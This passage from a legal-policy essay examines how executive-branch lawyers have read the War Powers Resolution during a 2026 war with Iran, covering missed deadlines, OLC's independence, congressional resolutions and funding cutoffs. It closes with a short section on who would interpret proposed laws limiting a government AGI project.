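
The administration was also inconsistent about smaller clashes. On May 7 American aircraft attacked the port of Qeshm and the coastal city of Bandar Abbas. Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026) reported that an American official said the United States did not see this as restarting the war. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that clashes earlier that week fell below the threshold of "major combat operations". But the statute depends on "hostilities" and never mentions major combat.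 If the May strikes on Iranian territory were too minor to restart hostilities, Trump needed to explain why the July strikes, which he called limited, did restart them.

The deadlines below follow from section 5(b). The three middle rows assume, for the sake of argument, that each event began new hostilities.

| Event in 2026 | Report due | Report sent | 60 days end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes begin, February 28 | March 2 | March 2 | May 1 |
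| Blockade begins, April 13 | April 15 | None known | June 14 |
| *Touska* disabled, April 19 | April 21 | None known | June 20 |
| Clashes in the strait, May 4 | May 6 | None known | July 5 |
| Strikes resume, July 7 | July 9 | Dated July 10 | September 7 |

Trump sent his July letter a day late, but the 60-day count began on July 9, when the report was due, so the second deadline was September 7. If he had certified that the forces needed the full 30 extra days to withdraw, the deadline would have been October 7. Under the "pause" that Hegseth had mentioned in April, the remaining 24 days would have run out on July 31.

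The middle rows show why the missing reports matter. If the blockade was part of the February war, then that war had not ended by May 1. If it was a new operation that put forces into hostilities, the president owed Congress a report by April 15, and the 60-day clock ran even without one. The administration could avoid both conclusions only by claiming the blockade involved neither hostilities nor an imminent danger of them.

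Even a sound argument for starting a new clock in July would not solve the legal problem in May and June. The memorandum may have ended the hostilities on June 17, but the first deadline had passed almost seven weeks earlier. On June 3, while officials were still insisting that the hostilities had ended, government watchdogs announced a legally required review of the war. Their announcement acknowledged that the conflict had lasted more than 60 days, as Gardenswartz and Bull reported in *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* (2026). This shows that part of the government was treating the war as unfinished, though it does not settle what the War Powers Resolution means.

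At an Appropriations Committee hearing in July, Senator Murkowski complained to Hegseth that a president could use a temporary ceasefire to end the 60-day clock "just at the moment that it becomes legally inconvenient", according to IANS's *Trump's Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026). The dates support her, since Trump ordered the ceasefire on day 36 and extended it on his own authority, and his administration announced its legal effect as the deadline arrived.

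Hegseth replied that "standalone Article 2 authorities" allowed the president to continue. That answer addresses whether the Constitution lets a president use force without Congress. It does not explain why the statutory time limit had stopped applying, unless Hegseth meant that Congress could not impose one at all. Murkowski also asked whether approving the administration's $87.6 billion request would authorize the war, an argument OLC had made about Kosovo. Hegseth said he would consult the Pentagon's lawyers.

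### After September 7

The second deadline passed without an end to the operations. The administration does not appear to have offered a public explanation like the May 1 letter, or to have publicly claimed the 30-day extension. Its legal position is therefore harder to identify than it was in the spring. In May, Trump could point to a ceasefire, but by September he had declared it over.

The conflict did become less intense. In late November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the two countries were still exchanging strikes but had not returned to the heavy fighting of the war's first weeks. Talks had stalled, and American forces were still enforcing the blockade. Trump had announced the blockade again on July 13, and the military had reimposed it on July 15, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships* (2026).

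By December 4 the blockade had turned back at least 163 vessels. The military had destroyed Iranian mine-laying drones on November 29 and December 3, and had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the strait in recent months. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Trump thought the escorts could last as long as necessary and saw no need to resume military action or reach a deal, because the blockade was working. A day earlier he had boasted of running the blockade "without even using major force" in a post quoted in CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

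Trump's description resembles a legal argument, though he was not making one. If the blockade is an alternative to military action, a lawyer might say that hostilities ended again sometime in the autumn. That lawyer could treat the escorts as self-defense and each attack on a drone as a separate incident. On the intermittent-hostilities reading, each new strike on an Iranian drone could then have its own 60-day clock. The clock for the November 29 strike would run to January 30, 2027, and the clock for the December 3 strike would run to February 3.

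American forces have enforced the blockade since July without any reported break, so it does not fit this pattern. Even if the blockade had a separate clock, starting when it resumed on July 15, the deadline would fall in mid-September. To keep the blockade outside the statute in December, the administration would have to argue that it does not amount to hostilities or that Congress cannot set a deadline for ending it.

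## How independent the president's lawyers are

Executive branch lawyers review military operations for the president who wants to carry them out. Judges have rarely reviewed how these lawyers interpret "war" and "hostilities", so trust in their opinions depends on whether they will tell a president no and whether the president then listens.

### What OLC expects of its lawyers

In July 2010 David Barron, then acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), told the office's lawyers in a best-practices memorandum to give "candid, independent, and principled advice" even when policymakers want a different answer. He wrote that they should ask the agency seeking advice for its own legal view, consult other agencies with a stake in the question, and have a second senior lawyer review the draft. They should also presume that OLC will publish its significant opinions.

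The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had issued similar guidance in May 2005, under a Republican president, so administrations of both parties have endorsed these norms. The norms did not prevent bad opinions, however. That same month, OLC approved Central Intelligence Agency interrogation methods in opinions that Barron withdrew four years later.

Precedent can constrain a president as well as help one. Harmon's acceptance of the 60-day limit still stood in 2011, so Obama's lawyers argued that the 60-day clock was not running. That argument is much harder to make about a large war than the claim that Congress cannot set a deadline.

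Career lawyers give OLC some continuity. In a court filing, *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (2026), Watzel describes himself as a career official who joined the office in 2017, so he has stayed through two changes of president. But the president chooses the office's head. The Senate confirmed Gaiser to that post by 53 votes to 45 along party lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Solicitor General Confirmed to Lead Key DOJ Advisory Office* (2025).

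Justice Department lawyers have sometimes risked their careers by resisting the White House. In 2004, White House officials pressed Attorney General John Ashcroft, who was critically ill, to approve a program of surveillance without warrants. Johnsen (2007), a former acting head of OLC, recalls that top department officials threatened to resign. Goldsmith, who led OLC at the time, was one of them. President Bush agreed to change the program, probably because mass resignations in an election year would have badly hurt him politically, not because he felt bound by a legal opinion. In the best-known case of OLC telling a president no about a military operation, nobody resigned and the president did not give way.

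### Libya, June 2011

American forces were still firing on Libya when the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired in May 2011. Morrison (2011), in *Libya and "Hostilities"*, cites a New York Times report of scores of American strikes after the handover to NATO. Caroline Krass, who had approved the start of the operation, was still acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC).

Krass and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, then told Obama that the American activities were hostilities and that section 5(b) therefore required him to end them or scale them back. Koh and the White House Counsel, Robert Bauer, disagreed, and Obama sided with them. The journalist Charlie Savage revealed the advice, and *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh* (Goldsmith 2011) summarized his story that night.

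In a later talk, Savage said Krass and Johnson had argued that the United States would not be in hostilities if it stopped firing missiles, according to notes in Lawfare's *Liveblogging Session 7*. On that view, Obama could have stayed in the NATO mission by supplying intelligence and refueling while allies did the shooting. He would have had to end the drone attacks and the strikes on air defenses, and he chose a reading of the statute that let him continue both.

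The process was also unusual. Normally OLC collects the views of interested agencies and then decides the question itself. The Attorney General or the president can overrule it but seldom do. Savage reported that this time the White House informally asked Krass for OLC's views and presented them to Obama alongside those of other government lawyers. Balkinization (2011), a law blog, repeated Savage's point that overruling the head of OLC was an unusual step.

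One can reasonably defend what Obama did because the Constitution makes the president responsible for executing the law, experienced lawyers disagreed about a word Congress had left undefined, and Koh defended the administration's reading in public and under questioning. But the public learned of OLC's disagreement from a newspaper. According to emptywheel's *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar’s-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing*, the Foreign Relations Committee invited the overruled lawyers to its June hearing, but they declined, so Koh was the administration's only witness.

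The law professor Bruce Ackerman criticized Obama for setting OLC's view aside, even though, as Morrison notes, Ackerman had devoted much of a book to attacking how the executive branch interprets the law. His criticism makes sense, because a president who can pick whichever lawyer agrees with him is less constrained than one who has to answer to a flawed office.

The episode also left later lawyers with Koh's testimony to cite, but no published opinion containing Krass's advice. If Savage's account is right, Krass thought that firing missiles was enough to create hostilities, a standard the 2025 boat strikes would easily meet. Under Gaiser, OLC accepted a broader exemption from the statute than the one Krass had opposed.

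### Questions and facts from the client

A president usually doesn't need to overrule OLC, because the White House writes the question and supplies the facts. In January 2026, before the Venezuela opinion became public, Executive Functions described how the White House could ask OLC only about arresting an indicted drug trafficker and leave out any other aims. Trump suggested such aims after the raid, when he talked about "taking oil" and rebuilding Venezuela "in a very profitable way".

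The question turned out to be close to that. Gaiser went further than the essay had warned, because he also applied the test for war. But he signed his opinion before Trump made the remarks about oil, so he could not have considered them. The officials who framed the question may have known more about the president's aims than they told him.

OLC's opinion on the boat strikes began in much the same way. According to Watzel, lawyers in the White House Counsel's Office who advise the National Security Council asked for it. The council's staff and other executive officials provided the facts, which OLC set out in an appendix.

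Every lawyer depends on clients for facts. In a lawsuit, the other side has a reason to look for errors in those facts, but no one has that role when OLC reviews a military operation. The facts about the boats were open to dispute. A records request from two civil liberties groups, attached to Watzel's declaration, cited reports that the Pentagon could not confirm who was aboard the first boat. The Pentagon had also acknowledged to senators that the boat turned around before the attack.

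The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) wrote most of its own precedents on the use of force. Executive Functions does not blame the lawyers who now have to work with them, but it warns that OLC could become a "convenient vehicle" for legally meritless claims that help an administration look as if it had taken the law seriously.

An administration can also avoid asking OLC for advice. Watzel, arguing for secrecy, told the court that officials who feared disclosure might "hesitate before seeking OLC's advice at all". His statement also shows how much OLC depends on the goodwill of officials whose plans it may have to reject.

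Law can influence a decision even when the legal arguments for it are weak. Kennedy's lawyers made strained arguments for the naval quarantine of Cuba, but the State Department's Legal Adviser, Abram Chayes, still considered law a "moulding factor" in the policy. Executive Functions says that judging whether law also shaped the policy on Venezuela requires knowing which lawyers took part and when, how independent they were, and what officials did with their advice. A published opinion rarely answers those questions, and the public can answer some of them about Libya only because someone talked to Savage.

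### The unreleased boat-strike opinion

The administration let members of Congress see OLC's opinion on the boat strikes but has kept it from the public. On October 15, 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Constitutional Rights requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. By then the military had attacked five boats and reportedly killed at least 27 people. The groups argued that the public should see an opinion that binds the executive branch, particularly since CNN had reported that this one covered cartels the administration had not publicly designated as terrorist organizations.

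OLC declined to speed up the request, and the dispute went to a federal court in New York. In March 2026 OLC told the groups that it had found two relevant documents. It released one with redactions and withheld the opinion in full, saying it was classified and privileged. On May 1 the Justice Department filed Watzel's declaration to support its motion for judgment.

The declaration describes in unusual detail how OLC produces war powers advice. OLC first gave the advice at a meeting with senior lawyers from the White House, the National Security Council and three other agencies. Several weeks later, a deputy in the office signed a memorandum that recorded the advice and explained it more fully. The memorandum is dated September 5, 2025, three days after the first strike.

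According to this account, lawyers gave their advice before the president acted, and several agencies heard it, which counts in OLC's favor. But writing out an argument helps lawyers find its weak points, and OLC finished writing out its argument only after the military had killed people.

Watzel defended secrecy by arguing that officials need candid advice and will not share sensitive facts if they expect them to be published. He warned that they might ask for less detailed oral advice instead. That is a danger because oral advice leaves even less to check later.

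His other arguments are weaker. He described OLC's advice as "one of many inputs" into a decision, while the groups quoted Randolph Moss, who wrote the Kosovo opinion, as saying that the executive branch typically treats OLC's view of what is lawful as "conclusive and binding". Both can be true, because OLC can decide what the president may do without deciding what the president should do. But the groups want to see the binding part, which is the legal conclusion.

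Watzel also argued that officials can publicly explain the legal basis for an action and still keep the advice behind it secret. They could therefore give the public one argument and rely on another, and nobody outside the government could tell.

Finally, he wrote that OLC could not separate any part of the memorandum for release. Yet OLC has released redacted opinions on Soleimani and Maduro in which readers can follow much of the legal reasoning. Those two operations were over, while the boat strikes were continuing. That difference could justify hiding targets and intelligence, but it is a poor reason to hide how OLC reads the War Powers Resolution.

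Barron's 2010 presumption in favor of publication included exceptions for classified and confidential material. Watzel explained that, in practice, OLC publishes with the consent of its clients, so the officials who asked for an opinion have a say in whether outsiders can criticize it.

### Requests from senators

Senators have also written letters asking the executive to release or withdraw opinions. On January 7, 2025, thirteen days before President Biden left office, Durbin (2025), in *Withdrawal and Release of Certain OLC Opinions*, urged Attorney General Merrick Garland to withdraw five:

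- a 1989 opinion that the president can override the United Nations Charter's ban on force, written about arrests abroad by the Federal Bureau of Investigation;
- the 2001 opinion on the president's power to fight terrorism without Congress;
- the 2002 opinion on invading Iraq;
- a 2020 opinion that Congress cannot require advance notice before the president leaves a treaty;
- the 2020 opinion on killing Soleimani.

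Durbin called these opinions outliers even by the executive branch's own standards. That description fits the 2001 and 2002 opinions, which would let a president start a full-scale war without Congress's approval. It fits the Soleimani opinion less well, because Engel applied OLC's usual test, though generously. Durbin's stronger objection to that opinion was that Engel had relied partly on the 2002 Iraq authorization. Majorities in both houses later declared that this authorization did not authorize force against Iran.

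Durbin also observed that OLC did not appear to have relied on the five opinions in its other public memoranda. But an old opinion can still become useful. A year later, Executive Functions expected that the administration might use the one from 1989 to justify the Venezuela raid legally. Withdrawing an opinion means an administration can't simply cite it, but a later head of OLC can write a new one.

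In the same letter, Durbin asked for 20 opinions and manuals on using the military inside the United States. The oldest, from 1953, is about using troops to help immigration authorities. National security is unlikely to still require keeping such a document secret, if it ever did.

In a letter on June 7, 2026, 38 Democratic senators asked Trump for the OLC opinion behind his claim that hostilities with Iran had "terminated", and for any opinion on using force against Iran without authorization (U.S. Senate, 2026). The first opinion may not exist, because Hegseth had attributed the ceasefire argument to the White House's lawyers.

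The senators made good use of the administration's published reasoning. In its April defense of the war, the State Department had written that whether an armed conflict has ended depends on the parties' intentions and actions. The senators cited this alongside Hegseth's statement that American forces were "locked and loaded". A government lawyer could respond with Koh's distinction between "armed conflict" and "hostilities". But senators cannot test OLC's argument until they see it, whether or not it relies on that distinction.

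OLC's recent advice may make such documents harder to obtain. *Office of Legal Counsel (OLC)*, Just Security's list of articles about the office, includes one on an opinion that executive privilege may cover a president's communications with private advisers. According to a Senate aide cited in *Trump seeks to install Elliot Gaiser into a lifetime judgeship in Texas* (McNeil, 2026), Gaiser has also argued that Trump does not have to comply with the Presidential Records Act, which governs the preservation of White House records.

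### A judgeship for the head of OLC

Presidents can reward their lawyers as well as ignore them. Rehnquist and Scalia led OLC before they joined the Supreme Court, and Moss and Barron later became federal judges. A lawyer who hopes to become a judge has a reason to please the president, but also a reason to avoid writing an indefensible opinion, because the Senate must confirm judges. These incentives don't show that any of these lawyers shaped an opinion to suit his career.

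In November 2026 Trump chose Gaiser for a lifetime seat on the federal district court in Dallas. McNeil reported that Senator Ted Cruz's office approached Gaiser the day after the midterm elections, and that the Judiciary Committee had his questionnaire by that Sunday. Republicans were about to lose their Senate majority and had little time left to confirm judges.

Fidell and Lepper opposed Gaiser's nomination because he had helped justify the Iran war and the boat strikes while at OLC. *This Lawyer Helped Pete Hegseth Kill Hundreds of People* (2026), published by Balls & Strikes, a site run by the campaign group Demand Justice, linked him to the deaths at sea. According to Watzel's declaration, a deputy signed the September 2025 memorandum, which complicates that charge. But Gaiser was already leading OLC by then, and he later defended the strikes to lawmakers.

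When Trump nominated Gaiser to lead OLC, partners at Gaiser's former law firm praised his "strong principles" and "sound judgment" in Boyden Gray PLLC's *Nomination of T. Elliot Gaiser to Assistant Attorney General* (May 2025). Cruz gave a more practical reason for making him a judge, saying that switching nominees so late in the year could leave the seat vacant, according to Raw Story's *Ousted GOP Senator gets last laugh as Trump admin withdraws judicial nominee* (2026).

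John Cornyn, the other Republican senator from Texas, made the decisive objection. He had just lost his seat after Trump backed his primary opponent. By custom, a senator can block a nominee for a federal judgeship in his own state by refusing to return a form called a blue slip. Cornyn refused to return his, saying that Gaiser was not from Texas and had not gone through vetting. "There's better qualified people to hold that job," he said (Birenbaum, 2026, *Sen. John Cornyn blocks Trump nominee for federal judge in Texas*). Trump attributed the refusal to hurt feelings and called on the Senate to override it.

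On November 30 Trump withdrew Gaiser's judicial nomination and chose Stephen Fahey, a Fort Worth lawyer whom Cornyn had recommended. The Associated Press's *Trump withdraws judge nomination after outgoing Texas Sen. John Cornyn objected* (2026) quoted Gaiser's reply that he was "a constitutionalist first" and that the Senate had the power of advice and consent. Gaiser still leads OLC. Its lawyers have little reason to see the withdrawal as a penalty for their advice on Iran or the boats, because Cornyn's stated objections did not concern war powers.

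## Whether Congress can override the president's reading

Even if a president's lawyers decide that the 60-day clock has stopped, section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution lets Congress order forces out of unauthorized hostilities by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. Congress did so in June 2026, for the first time since the statute took effect in 1973.

### The resolution of June 2026

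On June 3 the House voted 215 to 208 for a concurrent resolution directing Trump to remove American forces from hostilities with Iran. Republican leaders had postponed the vote in May, apparently because they expected to lose it.

The House had passed similar measures on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, but none got out of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Two of them apparently failed to qualify for the statute's fast timetable because the House had used a verb other than "remove", the word in section 5(c) (Anderson 2026, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*). The 2026 drafters copied the statute's wording closely.

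The Senate passed the resolution on June 23 by 50 votes to 48. Four Republicans voted for it and one Democrat voted against it, according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). Two other Republicans did not vote. A White House official told the network that the result had "no significance" and blamed "Republican absences". The absences probably did matter, since two more votes against would have produced a tie, which defeats a measure. But they do not invalidate the resolution, which passed under the Senate's ordinary rules.

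The official also made the legal argument that American forces had no hostilities to leave because the hostilities had ended with the April ceasefire. Section 5(c) and the 60-day clock both depend on the word "hostilities," which the statute does not define. A president who decides there are no hostilities can therefore treat an order to leave them as already obeyed, without having to argue that section 5(c) is unconstitutional. Finucane had expected the executive to answer a resolution on the boat strikes in much the same way.

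The resolution also exempted forces needed to defend the United States or an ally from imminent attack, as long as the president kept to the statute's time limits. Congress had good reason to include that exception, but the administration was already describing its operations in the Strait of Hormuz as defensive.

The White House could not keep giving its June answer after Trump told Congress on July 10 that the conflict had resumed. But his lawyers could still argue that the resolution applied only to the war that began in February. Under the administration's theory, Iran's breach of the June memorandum had created a new conflict, so Congress would have to pass another resolution.

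### What is left of section 5(c)

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) arose after the House, acting alone, voted to reverse immigration officials' decision to let a man stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that Congress can impose new legal obligations only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. The June resolution passed both houses but was not presented to the president. Most lawyers therefore expect that a court would strike down section 5(c), which Harmon had rejected on similar grounds in 1980.

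*H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution*, a memo by the campaign group Demand Progress, argues that section 5(c) survives *Chadha*. In that case, Congress had given the executive a power by statute and then tried to take back one use of it. The memo argues that a removal order under section 5(c) is different because the War Powers Resolution gave the president no power to fight, as section 8(d) confirms. The legal scholar Michael Glennon, quoted in The Nation, also regards section 5(c) as a use of Congress's own war powers. The memo quotes Representative Lester Wolff, a cosponsor of the 1973 House bill, who responded to colleagues' doubts about concurrent resolutions by saying that "the president is bound by the Constitution". No court has ruled on section 5(c).

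The distinction is real, but it may not save the provision. The Court's rule in *Chadha* concerned how Congress creates legal obligations, and it would be odd if Congress could skip the president's signature on a question as serious as war. Wolff's argument also has limited reach. If the Constitution already forbids a war, a resolution ordering the president to stop only restates an existing duty, and the dispute is again over whether the president had the power to fight, which OLC decides by its own test. If the president has the power, perhaps because he is responding to an attack, an order to stop imposes a new obligation of the kind *Chadha* covers. Just Security's Finucane and Bridgeman, who oppose the war, think the Supreme Court could distinguish *Chadha* but is unlikely to do so soon.

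Even if the June resolution is not binding, it weakens OLC's argument from Congress's acquiescence. Anderson points out that executive lawyers have cited nonbinding resolutions that supported a president, so they should give the same weight to one that opposes him.

Finucane and Bridgeman make a similar argument from *Youngstown*, the case about Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's will. They argue that Trump has been in the last position since June. This is a good argument for a judge, but OLC has not always treated objections from Congress as decisive. Both houses voted in 1994 that Clinton should have sought approval for the Haiti operation, but OLC later cited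 the operation as accepted practice.

### The votes after the fighting resumed

Since June, the House has voted twice more to remove forces, and the Senate has refused each time. The table lists votes in favor first.

| Date in 2026 | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| June 3 | 215–208 | |
| June 23 | | 50–48, on the House's June resolution |
| July 23 | 214–208 | 47–49, on a separate measure |
| September 15 | 220–204 | |
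| September 24 | | 49–50, on the House's July resolution |
| November 19 | | 48–51, on the House's September resolution |

The Senate began to retreat on June 24, when it rejected a separate resolution after Trump criticized the previous day's vote (Grisales, 2026, *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war*). Trump has called the votes "meaningless". By July 23 the United States was bombing Iran nightly (Zengerle, 2026, *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers*), but the resolution's supporters still lacked a Senate majority.

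On November 19 the Senate rejected a measure to end the Iran war, in its first vote on the question since the midterm elections. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who had voted in September to end the war, voted against the measure. Supporters argued that the war was illegal and had killed 23 Americans and cost at least $47 billion. Senator Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, called it "a war of necessity", according to IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026).

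DeCamp argues in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026) that these defeats did not repeal the June resolution, which is correct because a failed measure has no legal effect on one that passed. Senator Kaine told colleagues in November that Trump had never complied with the June resolution (Project Euthyna, *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51*, 2026). But the later votes weaken that resolution as evidence of Congress's view, because an executive lawyer can now say that the Senate objected once, by two votes, and then declined to object again after the fighting resumed.

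Procedural rules have also made it harder for the two houses to act together. A House member can force a vote on a concurrent resolution but not on a joint resolution, which the president can veto but which would be binding if it became law. The Senate's procedure for forcing a vote works much better for joint resolutions. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and can then schedule either kind, but *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson 2026) notes that they will still lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster on their own or to override a veto. A new concurrent resolution would probably face the same objections as the one in June.

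Many Democrats therefore want to cut off the war's funding in a bill that Trump needs. The first chance was a measure to keep the government open after December 11, to which Senators Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley proposed adding a ban on spending for offensive operations against Iran, including the blockade, unless Congress authorizes them. The military could still defend itself, gather intelligence and evacuate Americans, but the administration would have to notify Congress of defensive operations within three days. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said the proposal "seems pretty sensible to me", according to ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran* (2026).

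*Democrats Resist Defunding Iran War in December Showdown* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders and at least 20 other Democrats in Congress preferred to wait for their new majorities rather than risk a government shutdown over defunding the Iran war. *House Democrats To Immediately Vote To Defund Trump's Iran War* (Easley, 2026) reports that Adam Smith, who is due to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has said defunding the war will be among the new House's first acts.

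### Whether the statute works through politics

In May, Goldsmith wrote in Executive Functions that politics was the only constraint on the president's war with Iran, but he thinks the War Powers Resolution helps opponents build political pressure, "at least a bit". He cites the law professor Matthew Waxman, who argues that the resolution's 60-day clock and fast procedures help members of Congress act together and make it less risky for them to oppose a war already under way.

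According to Anderson, the deadline can give members of the president's own party a neutral reason to break with him, because they can object to a missed legal deadline without condemning the war. Senator Susan Collins did this on April 30, when she switched sides on the stated ground that fighting past the deadline was unlawful. A president who expects such defections has a reason to look law-abiding. The result is what Anderson calls "conspicuous compliance", in which the president offers a generous reading of the statute and adjusts operations to fit it, making the conflict with Congress less obvious.

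Trump's May 1 letter fits this account, because he claimed to have complied with the deadline and did not call it unconstitutional. Goldsmith presumes that Trump feared how Congress would react otherwise. The letter is good evidence that the statute affected what Trump wrote, but weaker evidence that it affected what he did, because the blockade continued and he had ordered the ceasefire more than three weeks before the deadline.

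President Obama's 2013 request to Congress on Syria also supports the political view, but it is weaker evidence of the statute's influence. The 60-day clock cannot explain the request, because the strike he planned would have ended long before the deadline. After a chemical attack near Damascus, Obama said that he could order a strike without Congress but would ask for its approval first. Britain's Parliament had just voted against taking part, and he did not want to act without political support. Congress never held a final vote, and Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons under a deal arranged with Russia.

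Lebanon in 1983 is a better example, because Reagan signed a law in which Congress overrode his reading of "hostilities". But the same law authorized the Marines' mission for another 18 months, which gave Reagan the time he needed. The law also left the meaning of the word unsettled, and in 2011 Koh still cited Lebanon as a precedent for the narrow reading.

Opposition to a war can also influence later laws. During Trump's first term, majorities in both houses voted to end American involvement in Yemen but could not override his veto. They later limited some of that activity through annual defense bills that he wanted to sign. Anderson suggests that the coalition formed during the earlier votes made this possible.

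The main evidence against the political view is that presidents have continued operations past the deadline with few consequences. Obama kept striking Libya, and Trump continued both the boat strikes and the Iran war. The second Iran deadline should have been an especially good test because it fell on September 7, two months before an election in which the war was a major issue. According to *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz 2026), American and Iranian forces had gone about a month without exchanging fire until August 31. Trump had good reason to extend that lull if the deadline was shaping the operation. Instead, American forces struck an island in the strait, Iran retaliated, and the deadline passed without even a public letter like the one in May.

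Defenders of the political view can answer that nobody sees the operations a president decides against. Perhaps Trump would have resumed heavy bombing in the autumn if he had not feared Congress. But he had other reasons for restraint, including depleted munitions and rising prices, so the lower level of fighting does not show that the statute worked. On the public record, the statute has done more to change how presidents describe and time their operations than to end them. The votes it forces still matter, particularly when a president later needs money from the same Congress.

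### Why courts have not ruled

Judges could decide what "hostilities" means, but they have avoided doing so for half a century. They have said that the question belongs to the elected branches, that Congress as a body had not yet clashed with the president, or that the people suing lacked standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. Anderson sees several ways this could change. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court held that judges should decide whether a president has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs. Service members sent to the war would probably have standing, though suing could damage their careers, and states might have it if the war cost them money. Congress could also authorize a lawsuit in its own name, which it has never done. Demand Progress reports that Representative Gregory Meeks has introduced a resolution directing the Speaker of the House to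 sue. At the session summarized by Brookings, Bridgeman said Trump had conceded in his May 1 letter that hostilities began on February 28, so a judge could find that the clock had started without defining the word. On September 24, NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional. The June resolution should help any plaintiff show a clash between the branches, but the Senate's later votes make that clash less clear, and Goldsmith expects courts to stay out.

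### Changing what the lawyers have to interpret

Congress could also rewrite the provisions that executive lawyers have narrowed. Just Security's Finucane and Bridgeman favor two bills first introduced in 2021. The Senate bill is called the National Security Powers Act, and its House counterpart is the National Security Reform and Accountability Act. Both would define "hostilities," clarify what it means to "introduce" forces into them, and automatically cut off money for non-defensive fighting that Congress had not authorized. The House bill would also make it easier to bring disputes to court.

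Congress could defeat several of the arguments presidents have used by defining "hostilities." If the definition included attacks by remote weapons on people who cannot shoot back, the exposure argument for the boat strikes would fail. The argument in Trump's May 1 letter would also fail if the definition said that a ceasefire does not end hostilities while a blockade continues.

But executive lawyers would still have to apply the definition, and experience with the reporting duty Congress added in 2023 is discouraging. As of May 8, Anderson knew of no public report on the *Touska* or the clashes in the strait, though the administration may have thought its March report was enough.

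Lawyers could also shift the dispute to another word, probably "defensive," because any realistic bill has to let a president respond to an attack. Trump has repeatedly called the Iran war defensive, and Democrats who support the Duckworth proposal admit that his administration might try to get around it. Naming a particular operation, as these Democrats do with the blockade, leaves lawyers less room than a general ban on "offensive" operations.

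Like the 60-day deadline, an automatic funding cutoff would require the president to win a vote in both houses to keep fighting. Officials would also face the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids them to spend money Congress has not provided and carries criminal penalties for deliberate violations. That could make a Pentagon budget officer more cautious than a deadline addressed only to the president would. But the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and it would be unlikely to charge someone who had followed OLC's advice.

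Executive lawyers have conceded more about Congress's control of funding than about its other war powers, and even Sofaer accepted that Congress could generally end an operation by cutting off its money. OLC would probably still make an exception for emergencies, as Koffsky did with the deadline, and it might revive its 2001 argument about responses to an attack on the country.

If a new Congress passed a large defense budget during an unauthorized war, OLC could use Moss's reasoning in the Kosovo opinion to argue that the new money had partly repealed a permanent, automatic cutoff. Congress could guard against this by repeating the restriction in every defense spending law.

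The 1973 ban on military spending in Indochina plainly covered the bombing of Cambodia, but two years later Scalia read the spending bans to allow the evacuation from South Vietnam. A funding ban is therefore likely to work best against a large, continuing operation that Congress has described clearly, and less well against a short one that may fall outside its definition.

Congress also has to get any such law past a president whose power it would limit. Bridgeman suggested at the Brookings session that supporters could put individual reforms into the annual defense bill, write them without mentioning Iran, or delay the date they take effect. A delay until January 2029 would exempt Trump and bind his successor, whose party is not yet known.

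## Who would interpret a statute on a government AGI project

Presidents have been able to narrow the War Powers Resolution largely because their own lawyers interpret it. The same problem would arise if Congress tried to limit a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work people can do. Congress has not passed such a law, but in 2026 members of Congress, an AI company and its chief executive proposed limits on advanced AI, while others argued that the government should take it over.

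### What the proposals would cover

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. It covers general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent "catastrophic risk", roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

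Obernolte and Trahan wrote the bill with private companies in mind. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and their definition of a developer covers entities operating in interstate or foreign commerce. A lawyer for a secret military laboratory could argue that the laboratory is not a developer, or that its work poses no catastrophic risk under the bill because it is lawful. OLC would make the final decision within the executive branch on whether the work was lawful, so a single OLC opinion could exempt the project from the emergency orders.

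Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, circulated a rival draft in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. The draft would let the government block a model that imminently risked the same amount of harm, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). But the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this would make a dangerous model very hard to stop. Anthropic promised changes after a backlash from safety advocates, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. For a government project, a judge who owed the executive no deference would be a more independent interpreter than OLC. However,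 the Commerce Department would have to bring the case, and its secretary is unlikely to sue to stop a project the president ordered.

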